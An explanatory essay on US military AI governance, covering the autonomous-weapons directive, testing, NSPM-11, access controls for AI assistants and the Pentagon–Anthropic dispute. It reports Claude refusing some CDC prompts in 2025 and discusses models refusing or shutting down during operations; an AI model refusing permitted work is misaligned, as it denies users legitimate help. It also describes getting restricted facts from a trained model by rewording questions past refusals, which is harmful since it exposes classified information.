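Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A later edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This includes weapons that an operator can override.

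The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but the glossary does not define "appropriate". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon statement that the directive keeps a human in the loop. The text contains no such rule, and adding one would leave the senior officials with no autonomous weapons to review.

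Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches for enemy air-defence radars and attacks them by itself. Before formal development, the Air Force needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials must verify that the drone will stay within the area and time its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The design must also account for risks to non-targets, such as a civilian airport's radar. The Air Force must have a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

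The Air Force must seek approval again before fielding the drone, and this time the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. It must now have tested, not just planned to test, how the drone performs against an enemy who tries to fool it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. It also needs a completed legal review, trained operators and a way to detect changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use. The senior review therefore depends on the other two procedures, since poor tests would leave the three officials with poor evidence for approving the weapon.

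Many weapons never go through this process. A gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles is exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects. Similar weapons that protect bases or uncrewed vessels are also exempt, as are jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. The directive does not apply at all to mines, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities.

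The armed service that wants a weapon first decides whether it is exempt. Under Pentagon guidance, the service is supposed to document that decision, but the working group that supports the senior officials advises on it only when a service asks. Civilian agencies have a similar weakness because they label their own systems. The directive leaves the services less room for argument than the "principal basis" test leaves civilian agencies, since whether a weapon can fire at a target nobody selected is largely an engineering question.

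In an urgent military need, any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out a duty to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, though this would not necessarily inform anyone else.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a bad weapon. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. An approval rate would be only partial evidence of whether the review has any force, because officials might approve every weapon either out of leniency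 or because the services had dropped weak proposals early.

### Test and evaluation

Testing applies more widely than the other two procedures, because every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, however the Pentagon buys it. In developmental tests, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, with someone playing the enemy. The directive also requires testers to look for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that nobody designed into its parts.

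For an AI system, even a simple claim about safety takes many trials. Suppose testers want to show that a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 times. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n trials without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the real rate is lower, the testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

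0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Reviewers need to test the model on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles if it makes no mistakes, or about 4,700 if it makes one. These figures hold only for conditions like those in the test, so results from summer daylight prove little about how the model will perform in snow or smoke.

Any later change to the model weakens this evidence. Wood and Hamilton explain that armies have good reason to retrain a model on new battlefield data, but that small changes to the data or the training process can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They add that testing can take longer than the supplier takes to build the next version. Troops may therefore ask for a newer version before testers finish with the current one.

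Directive 3000.09 only partly addresses changes made after a weapon is approved. Testers must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features, and should use automated tools where they can. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A service could retrain a model every month for a year without any single change being large enough to trigger a review, even though the twelfth model was very different from the first. Comparing each version with the approved one, as well as with the previous month's, would prevent this.

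*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that auditors at GAO compared the Pentagon's department-wide testing policies with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. GAO found that the policies were not fully consistent with these practices and made 13 recommendations. The first two practices are particularly important for AI, because if testers wait until the end, the supplier will often be about to replace the model they test.

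### Software that ranks targets

Military software might combine drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images to give an officer a prioritised list of forty possible targets. The officer chooses which ones to attack, and aircraft or artillery, not the software, carry out the attacks. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used against Iran, works broadly this way. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the deputy defence secretary made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

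Directive 3000.09 leaves two ways to classify such software, and neither leads to a senior review. If the software is separate from the guns and aircraft, it is not a weapon system and the directive does not apply. If it is part of a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack, because the definition includes software that points out potential targets to an operator or prioritises selected ones. The system would then need testing and a legal review, but not approval from the three senior officials.

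Under the directive, choosing a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, counts as selection by the operator, but choosing a general type of target does not. If the officer approves an attack on the eleven tanks on a certain road, the system is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead approves attacks on any tank of that model in the valley, and the software then finds the tanks and sends drones at them, the system is choosing its own targets and should go to senior review.

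The directive's categories do not depend on how carefully the officer chooses targets. An officer who accepts all forty targets in two minutes, an average of three seconds each, has still selected every one of them under the directive.

Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and software that determines the order in which an army attacks could reasonably count as part of a method. The narrower American duty refers to weapons and weapon systems, so US lawyers have more room to conclude that a ranking tool needs no review. The usual legal questions also fit a ranking tool badly, because no treaty bans ranked lists and a list does not itself injure anyone. Lawyers would need to find out whether troops who rely on the list can still tell soldiers from civilians, which would require the software's error rate and some knowledge of how officers use it.

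Testing is the easiest of the three to apply. Testers can run the software on old data where they know what each object was and count the mistakes. They should also have officers use the software, include some wrong recommendations and count how many the officers catch, because whether the wrong building gets hit depends on the officers as well as the software.

Critics disagree about how to fix the definition. CSIS argues that officials still read the directive as if it were about drones and missiles, even though software increasingly makes the important choices. It wants "autonomous weapon system" to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is built into a munition or runs as software that commands one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms.

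CSIS is right that command software belongs in the directive, but its definition would not cover the list of forty targets, because an officer's approval of each attack counts as further human intervention. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its proposed definition. The civilian "principal basis" test would suit this case better. If officers accept nearly everything on the list and would have chosen differently without it, the list is a principal basis for the attacks, and someone senior should have approved its use.

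### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a new AI strategy that requires the Pentagon to move much faster. In it, the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of its seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

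Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. The ability to meet this deadline is to be a main criterion when the department buys models. The order does not strictly require troops to use every new model within a month, but an office that reports on its speed every month will feel pressure to act as if it did. The strategy also calls for measures of cycle time, usage and mission impact. These do not include an error rate, although officials could count errors under mission impact.

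The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, because Congress requires it by law. The legal review and the senior review of autonomous weapons rest on the Pentagon's own directives, so in principle the board could waive either. A waiver would not release anyone from the law of war, but it would remove a lawyer's check on compliance before troops have the weapon.

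Only the deputy secretary can grant waivers under Directive 3000.09, and the strategy does not mention the directive or explain which rule prevails. It is also awkward that the under secretary for research and engineering, who has to approve each autonomous weapon before development, is the official Hegseth told to set up the board. Nothing public shows that the board has waived either review.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

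President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. Its policy has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and build or customise their own where those products do not fit.
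- **Assurance:** they must make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously.
- **Accountability:** they may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level.

The memorandum defines controllability as being able to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". This is a weak standard for a weapon, because corrective action can come after the harm. An army that watches its drones hit the wrong convoy and fixes the software the next day has arguably met the standard. Directive 3000.09 is stricter for operator-supervised weapons, requiring that operators be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The new edition of the directive would lose this important requirement if it adopted the memorandum's wording instead.

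The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance attached to it, which had prohibited some uses and required risk-management practices for others. Each agency's own policies stay in place until its head updates them. But the government-wide rules lapsed the day Trump signed, and their replacement was not due for another three months.

Several documents were due within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09 and then review it every year. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, had to issue a policy for governing AI in them, including reporting requirements. This policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian rules in M-25-21. A version of the "principal basis" test would then apply to target-ranking software whether or not it counts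 as a weapon, so the policy could matter more for such software than the weapons directive. Under the memorandum, a classified annex was also due by the same date.

A second group of tasks, due within 120 days (by 3 October), included standard methods for testing national security AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. Standard methods might ease the conflict with the January strategy, which treated testing as an obstacle. If every agency accepts the same test, a supplier has to take it only once, which makes the process faster without weakening it.

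The 90-day deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if its revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. He also asked about friendly fire and AI targeting recommendations. Others in Congress wanted binding rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

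It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described revising the directive as one of the remedies under debate, and used the existing senior review as their main example of current practice. This suggests that no new edition was public almost three weeks after the due date. The status of the policy on national security systems is also unclear. The memorandum does not require officials to publish either document, so outsiders might not be able to tell a missed deadline from a restricted document. Until a new edition appears, the 2023 text remains the best public guide to how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons.

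### Who is left to do the reviewing

The Pentagon has lacked the staff to carry out even good oversight procedures. In 2022, it assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a GAO report which found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A month earlier, Hegseth had told the whole department to become "AI-first". Three people can write guidance, but they are too few to monitor how a department of three million uses AI.

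In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees weapons testing. He told it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected that the changes would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. The office issued six rounds of redundancy notices between June and October 2025, before a budget measure paused such cuts across the government that November. Staffing later partly recovered.

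The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to Legis1. That is about 1.4 programmes per post with 126 civilian posts, and almost six with 30. The real workload was probably between these figures, since staffing recovered and some posts do not involve particular programmes. GAO concluded that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued. The office's staff worried that weapons would reach troops with unresolved problems, partly because many people with the relevant expertise had left.

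These cuts make the faster timetable harder to defend. A department can safely shorten reviews by hiring more testers and giving them better tools, so that they do the same work in less time. The Pentagon asked for faster reviews after cutting the staff who would have to do them. Automated testing may partly make up for the loss, but someone still has to design the tests and recognise when a result looks wrong.

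### Britain's broader starting point

JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It therefore covers target-ranking software without anyone having to show that the software is a weapon or selects targets by itself. Weapons still need an Article 36 review as well. Each of the main defence organisations must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI.

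A rule this broad also covers software that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes, so reviewers have to focus mostly on the few systems that could get someone killed. The senior officers work for the organisations that want the AI, as do many of the American civilian officials who accept its risks. But spreading the job across defence has one practical advantage over the Pentagon's arrangement, because a hiring problem in one central office would not leave everyone else without a responsible official.

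### How quickly a new model should reach the troops

Officials have a stronger case for speed than critics sometimes allow. Hegseth argues that AI models are improving so fast that troops should not have to work with versions that are months or years old. Wood and Hamilton describe how Ukraine's forces have adapted drones, software and tactics within days. An army that takes a year to approve each change will be equipped to fight the enemy as it was a year earlier. CSIS adds that Russia is already using fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, so waiting also carries risk.

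Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. Suppose that an army's current model mislabels 4 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, a new one mislabels only 2 per cent, and the army checks 10,000 civilian vehicles a month. During a six-month review, the current model would mislabel 1,200 more vehicles than the new one would have. Officers would catch some of these errors, but probably not all.

This calculation works only if the new model's error rate is 2 per cent, and the army can't know that until someone tests the model under the conditions in which troops will use it. A supplier's figure from clean, well-lit images is not enough. If the true rate in smoke and snow is 7 per cent, six months of early use would add 1,800 wrong labels. A rushed review may therefore fail to produce the evidence needed to justify fielding a better model quickly.

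A month is enough for some kinds of testing. A computer can run 3,000 stored images through a model in minutes, and testers who keep a good set of images can repeat this with every version. It takes longer to collect new examples from a new battlefield, to let a team playing the enemy look for ways to fool the model, and to learn how officers behave once they start to trust it. Some failures will appear only after months of use. No review before fielding, however long, would catch all of these, so the monitoring that Directive 3000.09 requires matters as much as the approval.

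Cutting rules is also riskier than it looks. Wood and Hamilton point out that many rules that seem pointless exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. They would keep the reviews and start them earlier, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies while systems are being developed. A defect found at the end can force a company to redo every version built on top of it, so early advice could save a lot of time. However, companies could ignore the advisers, and an adviser who has spent two years helping to build a weapon may find it hard to criticise. The officials who approve the weapon would therefore still need independent tests.

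The 30-day goal makes more sense for some uses than for others. If a new chat assistant summarises a maintenance manual poorly, the reader can usually check the manual, so waiting six months for a better assistant would be wasteful. A system that identifies targets should keep using the approved model until the new one has passed the same tests. In the meantime, the army could run the new model alongside the old one, without showing its recommendations to anyone, and compare the two. This would give testers evidence from real operations without putting anyone at extra risk.

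## Access controls and permitted uses

An official can approve a chat assistant for an intelligence agency without settling who may use it, which files it can draw on, or what staff may ask it to do. Access controls cover the users and files, and rules on permitted use cover the tasks. In 2026, a disagreement over rules on permitted use led to a court case between the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers.

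### How an organisation controls access

The first step in access control is to tell users apart, usually by giving each person an account. Authentication checks that whoever is logging in owns that account, for example by requiring an ID card and a PIN. Authorisation then determines what the account may open or change. Anyone who steals both the card and the PIN gets the same access as the account's owner.

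Most organisations set permissions by role. A benefits agency might let all its caseworkers read claims but let only supervisors change a payment. This is easy to run but crude, since every caseworker can read every claim in the country. Permissions by attribute are more precise, because the software compares facts about the person, the file and the circumstances. A caseworker might be able to open a claim only if it belongs to her office and she is using an agency laptop. But someone has to keep those facts correct. If nobody updates her record when she moves office, she may keep her old access for months.

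Governments add classification levels for national security material. The United States has three, based on how much damage a leak could do: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A clearance makes someone eligible to see material at a given level, but they must also need it for their work, a requirement known as need to know. An analyst of North Korean missiles with a Top Secret clearance may still have no right to read about spies in Moscow.

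Under the principle of least privilege, users get only the permissions their tasks need, whether or not they hold a security clearance. If an agency has 10 million files and an analyst's account can open only the 2,000 she needs, someone who steals the account can reach 0.02 per cent of the files. Older networks checked users when they logged in but made few checks afterwards. Under "zero trust", the software checks every request against the user's identity, device and permissions, even if the request comes from inside the building. If the analyst logs in from Virginia and a request from her account comes from another country twenty minutes later, the software can require new proof of identity or cut off access.

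AI makes overly broad file permissions more harmful. In many offices, far more people can open a file than need it, which did little harm while nobody took the time to look. An AI assistant can search every file its user can open within seconds. It can also infer sensitive information by combining files that are harmless on their own. An analyst with access to fuel orders, leave calendars and a catering contract could ask an assistant to work out the date of a secret exercise, even though no single file gives it.

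### An analyst asks about a report above her clearance

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks her agency's AI assistant when a foreign missile will enter service, and the answer is in a Top Secret report. Whether the assistant gives her the answer depends on how engineers built it.

In one design, the model answers from documents retrieved for each question. Engineers label every document with its classification level and the groups who may read it. When the analyst asks her question, the software searches only the documents she is allowed to open and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. She cannot extract the Top Secret report with a cleverly worded question because it never reaches the model.

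Access controls work for an AI assistant's searches only if each search runs with the analyst's own permissions. Giving the assistant one account with broad access and instructing the model to withhold whatever the user may not see is easier, but it puts restricted reports in the model's input, where the only protection is that the model usually follows instructions. Even if the model withholds a report, telling the analyst that she is not cleared for it reveals that it exists.

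In another design, engineers train the model itself on the agency's documents, including the report. Training makes small changes to billions of numbers, called weights. The report's contents end up spread across these weights, so there is no single file to label or lock. The model may give the date to the analyst as readily as to the agency's director. Engineers can train the model to refuse such questions or put a filter on its answers, but the analyst might still get the date by asking when the missile's crews will finish their training.

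Removing the report from a trained model is also harder. In the look-up design, an administrator can delete the file and its entry in the search index, and no later answer will draw on it. A trained model may need retraining without the report. Experts GAO consulted for a March 2026 report on privacy listed this persistence of data among the main risks of AI.

The safe rule is to treat a trained model as if it were as secret as the most secret document in its training data, and to give access only to people who are allowed to see all of that data. This is impractical for an intelligence agency that restricts information by need to know, because the agency might need a separate model for every combination of restricted topics. For secret files, it is clearly better to have the model look them up than to train it on them.

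### Authority to operate

Before a system runs on a US government network, a senior official must sign an authority to operate, formally accepting its security risk. The agency first rates how much harm a breach could do and picks matching security controls from a standard federal catalogue. Assessors then test the controls, such as encryption, login checks and backups, and list the weaknesses. The official reads the list and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk, perhaps with conditions.

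FedRAMP, a shared programme, lets agencies reuse evidence that other agencies have collected about commercial cloud services. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), ChatGPT and Grok both had to clear Impact Level 5 to join GenAI.mil. Level 5 is the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

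These checks concern security, so an assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong can still pass if it runs on a well-defended server. The official who signs off does not establish that the answers are accurate or that staff will use them lawfully, so agencies also need the reviews of high-impact uses and weapons. The evidence can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If a supplier replaces the model but leaves the servers and logins unchanged, most of the security file will still be correct, even though the assistant now behaves differently.

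### Staff who use public chatbots

Access controls protect a file only while it stays on the organisation's systems. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court and entered details about the family. The state's information commissioner found in 2024 that this had disclosed the information to an overseas company. The court report also contained errors that understated the risk to the child. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, which set off automatic security warnings. He was exempt from a block that applied to most of the department's staff.

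Both were authorised to read what they uploaded, so file permissions would not have stopped them. Nobody knows how common this is, because an organisation learns of a case only if an alert goes off or someone investigates. A ban helps, but staff can still use unapproved tools on their phones. Giving them an approved assistant for the same work removes most of the temptation, which is one of the better arguments for GenAI.mil.

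*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a 37-page instruction for people who build the Pentagon's software, which took effect on 8 September. Staff may not put non-public code, configuration scripts, schematics or documentation into generative AI tools that are unapproved or run outside the department's systems. For approved tools, officials want contracts to guarantee that suppliers will not share the government's data and prompts or use them to train outside models. This matters because, as in the analyst's case, the Pentagon can't take its code back once a supplier has trained a public model on it.

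The instruction also covers the tools' output. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same reviews and security tests as code a person wrote. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Teams must record which models and versions they used, so that if a model is found to introduce a certain flaw, someone can find the affected programs. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. These rules are sensible, but they require a lot of careful review, and AI can write code much faster than people can check it.

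Civilian agencies have less specific guidance on privacy. GAO's twelve experts identified ten privacy risks and thirteen difficulties in dealing with them. GAO then checked OMB's guidance against the ten difficulties that OMB could reasonably address. The guidance gave direction on two (staff skills and expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place) but did not fully address the other eight. It also didn't specify which kinds of privacy risk agencies should consider. GAO recommended that OMB update the guidance or help agencies share what works. OMB did not comment on the draft. These findings are based on expert opinion and a document review, so they identify gaps in the guidance but not how much data has leaked.

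One risk the experts identify is that an agency may collect health data to treat patients and later use them to train a model for something else. This can happen without a leak, since everyone who handles the data may have permission to see them even though the patients never agreed to the new purpose.

### Access is not permission for every purpose

A police officer who is allowed to search a licence plate database can use it to track a former partner. Every access check will pass, because the software can confirm that the officer has permission to see the file but can't reliably verify the reason for the search. Some systems make users enter a case number before they search. This deters casual abuse and gives auditors something to check, but a determined officer can enter a false number.

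AI extends what a cleared user can do with lawful access. An intelligence officer with access to location data could ask an AI assistant to list everyone who attended a protest and where each of them sleeps. That once took a team of analysts weeks, and that labour limited how often anyone did it.

Legislators can restrict the uses of an AI system by law, and an organisation can set its own limits through policy. A supplier can write limits into its contract or train the model to refuse some requests. Training is the least precise of these methods. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its prompts. A limit meant for the general public had interfered with the agency's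 work, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In June 2025, it gained authorisation for Impact Levels 4 and 5, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

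That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

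On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" language compulsory in the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems. He also raised the Defense Production Act, under which the government might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

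Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

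The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael cited the company's refusal, its power over how the model behaves, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If his account is right, it is the most worrying fact on the government's side, because commanders cannot plan an operation that depends on getting a supplier's permission by phone while it is under way.

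The designation also bypassed a check inside the department. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received its notice, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

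| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

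The San Francisco court suspended the government's actions on 26 March while it heard the case. In Washington, the judges declined on 8 April to suspend the other label. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As MeriTalk explained at the time, the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

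In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had not properly considered milder measures. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the ban and the order went much further than that.

Her order is also the best public account of what a supplier can do to a model once the military has it. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a deployed model. Its terms of use were only contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might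 tamper with a future version.

The Washington judges accepted a version of the argument about updates. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion at length and explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about the Pentagon's motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and did not cover a company that openly enforced its terms.

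The Pentagon tests each new version of a model before approving it, but a test can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, and the goal of fielding new models within 30 days leaves less time to find one. Updates from every other supplier carry the same risk, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

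On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

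### Who should set the limit?

The first argument for letting the government decide how the military uses AI is that voters elect the president and Congress, who answer to them for how the armed forces fight, but do not elect AI executives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that control over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. On this view, an AI company shouldn't decide how the military uses its models, just as a missile manufacturer doesn't choose its missiles' targets.

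There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set their own terms. If eight suppliers each did so, an operation could be allowed with one model and forbidden with another, and officers would have to learn all eight sets of terms. Phrases like "mass surveillance" have no settled meaning, so someone has to interpret them, perhaps during a war. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Another company might set limits that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as a ban on helping a particular ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over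 its lawful uses.

The case for supplier terms is that requiring AI use to be "lawful" rules out little. GAO reported in March that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law and that most of its existing privacy laws do not explicitly address AI. No statute requires a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A promise to use AI only lawfully therefore leaves the Pentagon to set many of its own limits. Secrecy makes this worse because people who might object in court seldom find out what happened.

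Suppliers also know things about their products that their customers don't. Amodei told Michael that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can warn against flying in icy conditions without interfering in how an air force operates. The Pentagon had already worked under usage restrictions for two years, so the terms were no surprise. If companies expect to be punished for naming a use their product can't handle, some will keep quiet. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies similarly warned Lin's court of a chilling effect on professional debate about risk.

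Supplier terms are a weak check because a supplier can't do much about a breach it can't see. Anthropic won much of its case in San Francisco by proving that it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. In that position, a supplier's terms would mostly bind officials who already meant to comply, and give whistleblowers a rule to cite.

The two sides were also closer than their language suggested. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, Anthropic's two restrictions would have barely limited the department in practice, and its real objection was to letting a company write them. But a spokesman's statement is not binding, and Anthropic wanted a promise it could enforce. In its *Brief of Petitioner*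 (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The courts are therefore deciding the narrower question of whether a company that refuses a contract term can count as a security risk.

Democratic accountability is a good argument for letting the Pentagon decide how it uses AI, but it is at least as good an argument for letting Congress decide. A statute on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary, and voters could change it through Congress. Officers would also not have to learn eight sets of terms. Until Congress passes such a statute, lawyers for either the Pentagon or a company will decide the limits, and neither group answers directly to voters.

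### New terms for suppliers

In May 2026, while the case was in court, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle signed agreements with the Pentagon to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). On its own, that phrase leaves the limits to the law and the Pentagon's interpretation of it. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them and weakens the bargaining position of a company that wants a restriction.

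National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, turns the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can block, switch off, weaken or "materially modify" an AI system. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring understands this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

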